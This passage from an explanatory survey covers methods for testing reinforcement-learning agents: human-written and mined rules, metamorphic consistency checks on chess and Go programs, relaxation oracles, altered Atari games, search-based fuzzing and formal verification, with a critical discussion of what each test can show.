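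Counting only fatal mistakes can also make a defender look better than it is. Small errors can raise the potential from 0.92 to 0.96 and then to 0.98. If the attacker next offers sets worth 0.5 and 0.48, another small error loses the game. Only that last error counts as fatal, although the defender also confused nearly equal sets earlier, when the potential was too low for the mistake to lose the game.

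### Giving away points in Go

Strong Go programs often give away points for nothing, which breaks a rule that human players take for granted. Go players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. White, who moves second, receives a fixed number of bonus points called komi. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes how AlphaGo Zero and similar programs trained with a komi of 7.5 to maximise their chance of winning, without information about the margin of victory. When these programs are ahead, they choose inferior moves and often win by only a few points.

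Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace the habit of giving away points when ahead to the reward, which is the same for a narrow win as for a large one. Their program models the chance of winning as 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + x))). Leaving komi aside, α is the expected lead in points, β measures how certain that lead is, and x is a number of imaginary bonus points. With β = 1 and x = 0, a 10-point lead gives a winning chance of 99.995%. After a move that gives away three points, the chance is still 99.91%. This difference is so small that the move is hard to tell apart from one that keeps the full lead, especially when a network has to estimate the chances.

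If the program evaluates the same moves as if it had to give back 10 points (x = −10), the good move has a 50% chance of winning and the move that loses three points has a chance of about 5%. Morandin and colleagues used this effect to build a family of players that average the winning chance over a range of imaginary bonuses or penalties. At one extreme, the player evaluates every position as if it were balanced, so it tries to gain every point. In a comparison on a 9×9 board, their program made fewer inferior moves than Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero that does not use the margin.

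A program that maximises its chance of winning can have the same difficulty in a losing position. In the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Lee's strategy put AlphaGo behind. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf writes that AlphaGo then began to play moves that made no sense to him. Some were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they lost points or wasted later opportunities. If every available move has a winning chance close to zero, the differences between those chances are small. But against a human opponent, these moves may still have hurt AlphaGo's chances, because staying close in points would have left it better placed to take advantage of a mistake.

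Using the margin as the whole reward would create a different problem. A program that maximizes its average score could choose a small chance of a huge win over a high chance of winning by half a point, and *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* gives this as a reason to expect weaker play. The rule against giving away points is also only a heuristic, because a player who is ahead may be right to give up a few points to remove a risk. An observer can fairly object only when losing points doesn't make the win safer.

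*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a compromise in KataGo, another program that learned by self-play. KataGo's search counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then adds a smaller amount for the score. This score term rises most steeply around the result the network expects and flattens out further away, so a remote chance of an enormous lead adds little. For most of the main training run, the term stayed between −0.4 and +0.4. On a full-size board, three points more than expected add about 0.04 if the final score is certain, as much as two extra percentage points of winning chance. In a game KataGo has already won, three extra points are therefore worth taking if they are safe, but not if they bring a serious risk of losing.

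### When costless violations matter

A violation is harmless only under the conditions assumed in the calculation. A White player that wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 would have lost by half a point with a komi of 6.5, which is also common in professional games. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* lists this among the drawbacks of programs that ignore the margin of victory, along with their poor play in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. Extra points that made no difference in training would have protected the program when the conditions changed. Morandin and colleagues report that their program beat a professional-level player even with a penalty of six extra points.

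Destroying a lone piece early gives the defender in the attacker–defender game the same kind of protection. On a board with K = 5 and one piece at level 0, a defender that tries to destroy the piece every turn always wins, and so does one that plans to spare it until level 4. If a fault reverses 5% of the defender's choices at random, the first defender loses only when the fault occurs five times in a row, which happens in about three of every ten million games. The second loses about 4% of its games.

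An observer may also need to predict an agent or learn from it. KataGo's score term was meant partly to make the program more useful to people analysing their games. If a program gets the same reward whether it keeps three points or gives them up, its choice of move doesn't show a student which is better. Someone who has only watched a defender spare pieces at low levels cannot tell whether it will spare one at the decisive level, K − 1, without testing that level directly.

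Lam and colleagues similarly argue against relying on average reward, because an agent's average over a set of test situations is limited evidence about situations outside that set. Testing can miss a systematic error in what the agent has learned, and that error can then cause rare but serious failures in use. A rule violation can expose such an error before it reduces the agent's reward. But an agent may also break a rule because it chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and the violation alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was an error or an arbitrary choice.

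If a designer needs an agent to obey a rule under changed conditions, obeying it is part of the task, even if the original reward leaves it out. The designer can add the new conditions to training or change the reward, though changing the reward may cause new problems. For example, a small penalty for each turn would encourage a defender to destroy a lone piece immediately. But with a penalty of 0.11 per turn and K = 20, losing on the first turn would earn −1.11 and winning on the twentieth would earn −1.2, so the defender would do better to lose immediately than to win that late.

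## Tests built from rules that people write or that are mined from the agent

The empty-set rule follows from a theorem about the attacker–defender game. Most tasks have no such theorem, so a tester needs another source of rules. People who understand the task can write them, or a program can extract rules from the agent's behaviour and check whether the agent applies them as widely as it should.

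### Rules that people write

In 2022, Lam and colleagues adapted CheckList, which tests language software using rules that each cover a family of sentences. Their version, CheckList for reinforcement learning, tests an agent's predictions rather than its actions.

The agent played Tug-of-War, a two-lane strategy game. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings there, which produce troops that march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's two bases. Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree of possible moves and outcomes over the next two rounds. One learned component picks promising purchases for both sides, another predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and a third estimates the chance of winning from there. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of other trained agents.

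A program stores the search trees from the agent's recorded games in a database, including the troops, buildings and base health in every predicted state. The user writes a condition that should never be true, such as a base having more health after a round than before it. The program turns the condition into a database query and shows how many predictions match at each decision. The user can then open the tree to inspect those predictions. For symmetry rules, the program also swaps the lanes or the players in the recorded states and reruns the agent's predictions on the altered states.

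Some of the researchers who had built the agent tried this on a game it had lost, which contained 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of these, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than 5 health points, which the game does not allow. The agent's own top base gained health in only 2,403. In 663 predicted states, the agent had a troop called an immortal but no building that could produce one. The same check on banelings, a cheaper troop that the agent bought more often, found two violations. The researchers suspected that the agent had too little experience with immortals.

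These counts don't show how much the errors affected play. A false prediction changes the agent's action only if it changes which purchase looks best. If the model added ten health points to a base after every purchase, for example, the ranking of purchases might be unchanged. The developers did not test whether correcting the predictions would have changed any purchase or kept the agent from losing.

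Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none had seen the game or the agent before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they used the tool for the rest of a two-hour session and wrote 126 rules.

The researchers checked every rule against the game. They judged 98 to be sound, so any violation was a real flaw in the agent's predictions. They called another 12 "suspicion" rules, which usually hold but have exceptions. For example, one participant expected the enemy's base to lose health whenever the agent had banelings and the enemy had bought no buildings for immortals. The remaining 16, about one rule in eight, were unsound because the participant had misunderstood the game, so their violations gave no information about the agent. The software cannot tell these kinds of rule apart, so an unsound rule with thousands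 of violations looks like a serious flaw until someone who knows the game examines it.

The researchers sorted the other 110 rules into four categories:

- 61 causal rules, under which one thing cannot happen without another, such as troops appearing without a building to produce them
- 22 symmetry rules
- 20 rules about values out of range, such as base health outside the limits of 0 and 2,000
- 7 monotonicity rules, such as the one against base health increasing

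The largest group of causal rules, 26 of the 61, concerned wins and losses that the agent should not have predicted. One participant wrote that if the agent's top base has no health left, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero. Read literally, this rule counts a predicted chance of one in a million as a violation, and many networks produce probabilities that approach zero without ever reaching it. A tester therefore has to choose a tolerance, like the 5 health points in the developers' rule, but a tolerance that is too generous hides real faults. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), who describe a tool for testing reinforcement learning agents in *Gimitest*, say that many rules about how outputs should change with inputs reveal few faults because their tolerances are too generous or because they check only trivial properties.

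People also can't write rules for behaviour they don't think of. One participant wrote 41 sound or suspicion rules but concentrated on the limits of a few quantities. Another wrote only 13, which covered 10 of the 15 subcategories the researchers had identified. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much of the agent's behaviour they test.

The method also requires a search tree that people can read. AlphaGo's tree would qualify because it consists of Go positions. MuZero, a later program, searches over learned internal codes, and nobody can write a rule about base health or captured stones for those. The defenders in the attacker–defender game have no search tree, so a tester can check only their choices.

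### Rules mined from the agent

An agent may act sensibly in one situation and badly in its mirror image. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method for testing for such inconsistencies. LEGIBLE extracts rules from a trained agent's play, extends them to related situations, and checks whether the agent earns more reward when forced to obey the extended rules.

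First, the agent plays 600 episodes while a program records every state and action. The program divides each numerical input, such as the distance to another car, into ten intervals. A rule-learning algorithm then looks for short conditions that separate the states where the agent took an action from those where it didn't. These conditions are positive rules, which describe when the agent takes an action. The algorithm also finds negative rules, which describe when the agent avoids an action, by comparing states where the agent gave that action the lowest value with states where it chose it.

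The algorithm favours inputs that seem to have influenced the agent. It estimates this influence by making small changes to a state and checking how the agent's choice changes. It keeps a rule only if the rule agrees with at least 90% of a separate set of records and applies in at least 1% of situations.

Next, a person describes the symmetries of the task. In the video game Pac-Man, rotating the board by 90 degrees should rotate the correct move too, so a rule about going north becomes four rules, one for each direction. In driving tasks, the researchers swapped left and right lane changes and extended rules about one nearby vehicle to the others.

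Finally, the agent plays with the extended rules applied. If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the program takes it. Otherwise, it blocks the actions that negative rules forbid and takes the highest-valued action that remains, or a random action if none remains. The researchers compared the average reward with what the agent earned without the rules, over 250 episodes in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. They counted a statistically significant gain as a weakness in the agent.

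For example, in a small Pac-Man level the algorithm found that the agent avoided going north when there was a wall to the north and the nearest food was in another direction. Rotating the board gave the same rule for east, south and west, and enforcing all four rules raised the agent's reward. The rules are safe to enforce because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and loses the usual one point per time step. It can get the same result by choosing to stand still, so blocking a move into a wall never removes a useful option.

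In a larger level, the algorithm mined a similar rule for north with only two conditions, but its rule against going south had six conditions and its rule against going west had four. This suggests that the agent had learned to avoid walls to the south and west only in more specific situations.

Tappler and colleagues trained and tested five DQN agents in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. The table gives the average reward of these agents alone, after twice as much training, and with a combination of helpful rules enforced. The last two columns give the share of rule sets that revealed a weakness, for the extended rules and for random rules of similar length and number.

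| Task | Agent alone | Twice the training | Rules enforced | Extended rules | Random rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | 13% | 1% |
| Small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 | 11% | 3% |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 | 8% | 4% |
| Medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 | 9% | 0% |
| Pac-Man, original | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 16% | 0% |
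| Original, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 14% | 3% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 5% | 14% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 11% | 6% |

The largest effect was in the fast highway task, where the average reward roughly quadrupled, although the paper's text gives the increase as 273%. The smallest was at the intersection, where the gain of 1.2 points is less than 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. In Pac-Man, rules raised the reward by 20% to 52%, while doubling the training made little difference.

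### What a gain in reward shows

If an agent already followed the extended rule wherever it applied, enforcing the rule would change nothing. A real gain therefore shows that the agent broke the rule somewhere and lost reward by doing so. The size of the gain depends on how often the rule changes the agent's action and how much each change is worth. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ the same policy with the rule enforced. The difference in their expected reward is

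J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) A(s, π′(s)).

Here γ is the discount factor and d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s while the rule is enforced. A(s, π′(s)) is the advantage of the enforced action, the extra reward the agent could expect from taking that action once and then returning to its own policy. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the advantage is zero wherever the enforced action matches the agent's own.

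*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this identity to compare a trained network with a set of rules extracted from it. Such rules can disagree with the network often and still perform almost as well, if the disagreements occur where both actions are about equally good.

For the same reason, enforcing a rule cannot reveal violations that don't reduce the agent's reward. If a defender broke the empty-set rule only where it could still win, forcing it to obey would add no wins, and a tester who looked only for gains would report no weakness. This is an advantage if the tester cares only about reward under the training conditions, but the absence of a gain is not evidence that the agent has learned the rule.

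Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *ORCAID* when they adapted the method to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a joint. They mirrored the rules they had extracted and made the agents follow the mirrored versions. In two simple tasks the agents already acted optimally, and no rule improved them. In harder tasks the gains were mostly small. The best mirrored rules raised the reward by 4.2% for a simulated swimmer and 2.9% for a running robot. Each figure is the best result from many attempts, so chance may account for part of it.

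A gain doesn't always have the explanation the method suggests, either. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended ones. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may have fitted those tasks poorly, or that the agents had other faults that random rules happened to expose. If an agent drives badly enough, many changes to its behaviour will help, and a gain is then weak evidence about the particular rule. On the highway, only 5% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, and at the significance threshold the researchers used, rules with no effect would produce apparent gains in about 2.5% to 5% of tests.

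Part of a gain can also come from the original rule, which the extended set includes along with its new versions. The agent may break a mined rule in up to 10% of the cases the rule covers, so enforcing the original rule may correct lapses in situations the agent mostly handles well. To isolate the failure to generalise, a tester would have to enforce the original rule alone and compare the two gains.

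Mining rules from the agent can also miss faults. If an agent has not learned to avoid walls in any direction, mining finds no rule about walls to extend. A rule must also apply in at least 1% of situations, which excludes rare cases even when a mistake there would be obvious and serious. A rule that describes a bad habit can pass the filters too, because the algorithm checks only whether a rule describes the agent accurately. Enforcing the habit more widely would probably lower the reward, so the tester would discard the rule without learning that the original behaviour was a fault.

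Mined rules are also limited by their form. Most compare one input at a time with a threshold, so together they divide the possible states into boxes. Garrido-Merchán proves that such rules are inefficient when the correct boundary between two actions slants across several inputs. With d inputs and m intervals for each, the number of boxes that the boundary crosses grows as m^(d − 1). Perfect defence has such a boundary because it compares two weighted sums. With K = 5 the defender has 12 inputs, and even four intervals for each would give a number on the order of 4^11, about four million. The empty-set rule is much easier to express because, for an empty set B, it needs only the condition that all six of B's counts are zero. An algorithm could therefore recover this rule from a defender that obeys it, but describe the rest of the defender's strategy badly.

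Enforcing rules can also help correct an agent. Tappler and colleagues combined the rule sets that had helped individually, adding each one only if the average reward rose again. Garrido-Merchán did something similar in a key-and-door game with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate the expected reward exactly. A program edited the extracted rules and kept an edit only if this reward increased, so a useless edit could not be kept by chance. The edited rules reached the highest possible reward in every run.

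LEGIBLE does not change the network. The agent and the rules together conform to the extended rule, but without the rules the network would still select the wrong action. Tappler and colleagues plan to train the improvements into the network so that it no longer needs the rules.

### Agents with the same rules and different behaviour

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found that two agents can yield the same mined rules and still behave very differently. Testing only one of them may therefore not show how the other behaves.

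Liu trained eight agents to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing it left or right. The state consists of four numbers, and Liu divided the values of each into four ranges, which gives 256 boxes. A program recorded a rule for a box if the agent had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of its visits. Two of the agents both had a rule for 77 of the boxes, and their rules gave the same action in all 77. Of all the distinct rules found in either agent, 58% were found in both.

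Liu then collected 10,000 new states, half from each agent's play, and compared the actions the two agents would take. The agents agreed in 51.4% of the states. Always guessing the action that each agent took more often in its own games would have been right in 51.3%.

The rules are compatible with such a result. Suppose two agents each take a rule's action in 70% of the states in a box. They agree 58% of the time if their exceptions are independent, and only 40% if the exceptions never coincide. The program also collected its rules during training, when the agents sometimes tried actions other than their preferred one, whereas the comparison used only each trained agent's preferred action. Liu points out that the boxes are coarse and that the agents spend time in different situations. In states from the second agent's games, the first agent chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000, while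 the second split its choices almost evenly.

How well extracted rules perform can depend heavily on which actions the program records. In a second task, swinging up a jointed arm, Liu combined the rules of all eight agents into a single player. This player averaged −443 when the program extracted the rules from the actions tried in training, and −142 when it extracted them from the agents' preferred actions. The worst possible score was −500. The two sets of rules covered almost the same share of situations, so measuring only coverage would not have revealed the difference.

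### Enforcing rules during training

If rules can improve a trained agent, it seems natural to impose them from the start. Liu tried this by masking, or setting the probability of a forbidden action to zero. Whenever the pole-balancing agent entered a box with a rule, the mask allowed only the rule's action.

When an agent has only two actions, blocking one leaves it no choice, and this removes the learning signal. The training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more or less likely according to the reward G that follows it. It does this at each step with the term −log π(a|s) × G, where π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action. If the mask fixes that probability at 1, its logarithm is 0 whatever the network outputs, so the step contributes nothing to training. This happened on 37% to 74% of training steps in Liu's runs.

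The rules also became almost impossible to correct. Every 50 episodes, the program extracted them again from the agent's play, but in a masked box the agent could only do what the existing rule required. On average, the mask had produced 68% of the observations behind the final rules. The program withdrew no rules in any of the eight runs.

The effect on performance varied widely. The average score fell from 327 without rules to 272 with them, out of a maximum of 500. Three agents improved, one of them from 154 to 500, but all four that had reached the maximum without rules did worse. One of those four scored 96, but its network scored 486 when Liu switched the rules off. The network had learned to balance the pole well, and the rules were overriding its good decisions. Across all eight runs, the networks averaged 225 without the rules they had trained with, so most had come to depend on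 them.

These rules were the agents' own early habits, and nobody had checked that they were sound or that they raised the reward. Some of the damage may come from bad rules and some from the missing learning signal, and Liu does not separate the two. But a mask that enforced a sound rule would also remove the signal whenever it left only one action. The problem is less severe in a game like Pac-Man, where blocking a move into a wall usually leaves several actions.

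The defender in the attacker–defender game has only two choices. If a designer trained it with a method like REINFORCE and masked the option to destroy an empty set throughout training, the defender would obey the empty-set rule in every game. But it would get no direct training on the choice between a piece and an empty set, so the designer would need to test that choice again before the mask could be safely removed.

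## Tests that compare an agent with itself or search for violations

In most chess positions, nobody knows for certain which move is best, so a tester can't mark a strong program's moves as right or wrong. But the tester may know how two of the program's answers should be related, as with the mirrored lanes in Tug-of-War. If the players swap colours, pieces and turns, the player to move has exactly the same chances as before, so if the program's estimate of those chances changes, at least one of its two estimates is wrong.

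Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when they can't specify a program's correct output. Gross and colleagues point out that a program has a fault if it breaks any of the relations being checked, but it can satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

### Pairs of situations with related answers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) write a consistency rule as P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …). P is a human-verifiable relation between situations, f(x) is the program's answer for situation x, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds.

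They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It estimates the result of a game on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in the main experiments its search examined 400 positions before each estimate. The researchers used four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the estimate.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends should not change the estimate either, because the estimate already assumes good play.
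- Swapping the two sides should leave the estimate for the player to move unchanged.
- On a board without pawns or castling, direction has no meaning, so rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

| Check | Positions | Estimates differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
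| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If draws were impossible, a difference of 0.5 would mean a 25-percentage-point difference in the chance of winning. The violation rate depends heavily on how much difference the tester tolerates, and for rotated boards it falls from one in five at the strictest tolerance to about one in a thousand at the loosest. The rows are also hard to compare. The rotated boards were random arrangements of eight pieces, which rarely occur in master games, and the researchers took the largest difference over seven transformations of each board. The other checks used positions from real games and made one comparison each.

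More search made Leela more consistent, but violations fell by a smaller factor than search grew. Searching 3,200 positions instead of 400, eight times as many, reduced the number of violations on recommended moves by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the tolerance.

As with the Tug-of-War agent's false predictions, a wrong estimate does not prove that Leela would choose a bad move. But some violations did involve bad moves, including a blunder that Leela recommended.

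Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. A program that rated every chess position as 0 would pass all four. A defender that always destroys the empty set would pass the symmetry check, in which A and B are swapped, but would break the empty-set rule every time.

Passing one check is also weak evidence of passing the others. Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to forecast events and checked whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. When they instructed the model to consider both versions of the question, the share of pairs with sums that missed 1 by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions that got clearly different answers when reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

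The checks on chess boards follow from the rules of chess, whereas the Go tests in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rely on a program's estimates. The researchers made pairs of positions by adding one or two meaningless stones to an original position, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. A stone counted as meaningless if placing it instead of passing changed the winning chance by no more than 10 percentage points, as estimated by the Go program KataGo using 800 simulations, or imagined continuations, per move. A test succeeded if the program under test chose a good move in the original position but, after the stones were added, chose one that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points.

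They tested the networks of four Go programs, without search, on 99 recorded games. With up to two added stones, they found a losing move in 92% of games for KataGo and in 96% or 97% for the other three. Search reduced failures: on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, KataGo failed in all of them without search and in 13 with 50 simulations per move. With only one added stone and 50 simulations, it failed in four.

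These percentages are the share of games with at least one failure, not violation rates. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, so a program that failed in exactly one altered position per game would score 100%, although its violation rate would be less than two in a million.

The verdicts also depend on KataGo's evaluations, which can be wrong, so Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after more thought. They could recognise all the losing moves chosen by networks without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. For the other 30%, the evidence that the move was bad is the stronger program's evaluation.

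*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares only the final results of agents built on language models, because their actions are hard to compare directly. If two wordings of a request should lead to the same booked meeting, the agent can take different steps but must leave the calendar in the same state. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) instead checks how robots carry out their instructions, because a robot can reach its goal in an unsafe or erratic way.

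### Easier versions of the same task

An agent can fail without making a mistake, so a tester who counts every failure as a fault will sometimes blame the agent wrongly. For example, a car may crash because another driver left it no way to avoid the collision. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones by comparing a situation with an easier version of it, which they call a relaxation.

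A situation t is easier than s if, for every policy that someone could use in s, there is a policy for t that succeeds whenever the original would have. Removing a car from a road meets this condition, because a driver can steer exactly as before. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and let F\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often in the easier situation, then

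F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s) ≤ F(π, s) < F(π, t).

The agent therefore fails from t more often than it has to. For instance, if it crashes 10% of the time in heavy traffic and 30% of the time with one car removed, a tester who doesn't know how to drive can still conclude that at least 20 of those 30 percentage points were avoidable.

Eniser and colleagues tested agents in three games, removing cars in a highway game, lowering the ground in a moon-landing game, and smoothing the terrain for a walking robot. A program gathered varied situations by making random moves and ran the agent from each. When the agent failed, the program tried up to 500 slightly harder versions, looking for one where the agent succeeded. It kept random events the same in both runs, so a success in the harder version showed that a better policy could have avoided the failure.

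The highway game was simple enough to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. The situations the program gathered contained 79.8 avoidable failures on average, and the relaxation test identified 71.2 of them. In the moon-landing game, at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a fault would have at least doubled the apparent number of faults.

Fixing the random events means judging the agent with hindsight. A driver who overtakes when it is nearly always safe may still crash because a car happens to join the road, and some other policy would have avoided that crash. A slower version of the test instead compares failure probabilities, each estimated from 50 runs. It found 553.2 faults in the highway game, close to the 588.7 found by exact calculation.

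But the proof applies to true probabilities, and estimates from 50 runs are noisy. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in a situation and in all its harder versions. Each harder version has a 0.5% chance of showing no failures in 50 runs, so among 500 versions, the chance that at least one shows none is more than 90%. The test would then almost certainly report a fault that the comparison hasn't established. A tester can avoid this by comparing the reported pair again with fresh runs.

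A pass proves little, because the agent may do equally badly in both versions, or the tester may have chosen the wrong changes. Small changes work best. Removing every car from a busy road, for example, would reveal few faults, because an agent that can handle the busy road is unlikely to crash on an empty one.

People designed these relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* generates them automatically for classical planning, where the rules of the task are fully known and each action has a predictable result. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, by Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, compares policies in the same setting. If another policy produces a better plan from the same situation, the tested policy's plan was not the best possible.

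A tester could apply relaxation to the defender without knowing the defender's perfect strategy. If the defender beats a perfect attacker from some position, it could also force a win from that position with one piece removed, so losing from the smaller position would be an avoidable error.

### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made much larger changes to Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. In *Pong*, they made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent.

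Researchers took agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and tested them, without further training, on about 30 variations of 17 games. Average scores fell substantially for every type of agent. They then compared agents with about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. People's average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games and lower in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

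The figure of 10 in 15 overstates how often agents fail on easier games, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents had already done badly. Practice may also have raised the human scores, since no comparison group kept playing the original game. Neither problem affects the individual cases. Parked cars make a road easier to cross, so an agent that does worse when the cars are parked has failed in a way it could have avoided.

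Whether this counts as a fault depends on the agent's task. The highway test removed one car from a road where traffic varied anyway, so the agent could have met something similar in training. The *Freeway* agent had never seen a stopped car, and its reward did not depend on how it would respond to one. Its failure shows that it had not learned a general way to cross roads, but is not evidence that it plays the original game badly.

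The *Pong* variation reveals more about what the agent learned. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. Earlier work found that agents did this, and that their scores dropped when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agent seem to be watching the right things.

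### Searching for failures

Testers can find more violations by searching for them than by choosing situations at random. A genetic algorithm keeps the situations in which the agent breaks the rule most severely, combines and alters them, and repeats. Fluri and colleagues used one to look for chess boards that Leela evaluated differently when the board was rotated 180 degrees. Among 50,000 boards, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of boards chosen at random, and for between 0.2% and 0.5% of boards in three runs of the search.

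In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) applied the method to whole episodes. They tested two DQN agents. One had to balance a pole on a cart, and they counted a fault if the cart left its track, but not if the pole fell. The other had to rock a car back and forth until it could climb a hill, and they counted a fault if the car went over the opposite edge.

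The program STARLA starts by running the agent from random situations and recording the episodes. It then scores each episode by its total reward, the probability of a fault according to a classifier trained on earlier episodes, and how strongly the agent preferred the actions it chose. Episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault or weak preferences are the most promising for finding faults.

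STARLA creates a new episode from two existing ones that pass through similar states, meaning that the agent gives each action nearly the same value in both states. It joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other at those states. Occasionally it alters a state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. After at most ten rounds, it runs the best candidates to see whether the agent really fails.

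| Task | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, random testing | Faulty episodes, STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| Hill climb | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |

STARLA found 32% more faulty episodes on the first task and 19% more on the second. These figures exclude the random episodes it started with. Including them in both the testing effort and the results reduced the advantages to 25% and 11%.

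The cart-and-pole agent was weak. It kept the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200, and random testing produced a fault in about one in three episodes. The experiment therefore shows that the search finds more instances of a common failure than random testing does, but it gives little evidence about how well the search would find a rare one.

Some of the reported faults also involve altered observations. When the agent departed from a joined episode during the final run, the program showed it the state from that episode instead of the real one. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this as similar to sensor noise, because 94% of the replaced states in the cart-and-pole task were within a cosine distance of 0.25 of the real ones. Cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, and 0.25 allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between them, so some of the replacements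 may have been quite different from the real states.

Later studies disagree about which parts of a search are useful. MDPFuzz, published in 2022, is a fuzzer, a program that makes many random changes to test inputs. It keeps a changed starting situation if the agent then earns less reward, or if the episode passes through unfamiliar states. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original code. For example, in one task it stored the final states of episodes instead of the starting ones. They rewrote the program and tested it on seven tasks. In most cases it found more faults without the part that looks for unfamiliar states.

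*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing on more capable agents, which failed 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests. It counted a failure only if a separately trained agent succeeded in the same situation. This rules out impossible tests but also discards any failure the two agents share. MDPFuzz found the most failures overall, while SeqDivFuzz, which is designed to explore, found more varied ones. On simple tasks, random testing did better than many of the search methods. The two studies are compatible, because a program can be faster than its rivals even if one of its parts slows it down.

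A failure found by search is a real failure if the situation can occur. But the share of failures among the situations a search tries is not the agent's violation rate, because the search picks difficult situations. For example, 44% of STARLA's episodes were faulty, while random testing puts the agent's fault rate at about 33% for the distribution of starting situations it samples. A search that finds nothing shows only that this method did not find a violation within its budget.

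### Proof for every state in a region

If an agent breaks a rule in one of every 100,000 states, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the violation is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 99%. A tester would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Even a search that was nine times as likely to find a violation on each attempt would miss it 91% of the time in 1,000 attempts. If all 1,000 random tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.3%.

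Formal verification checks every state in a chosen region, including states nobody thought to test. The tester describes the region and the forbidden output in mathematical terms. A program called a solver then either finds a state in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists.

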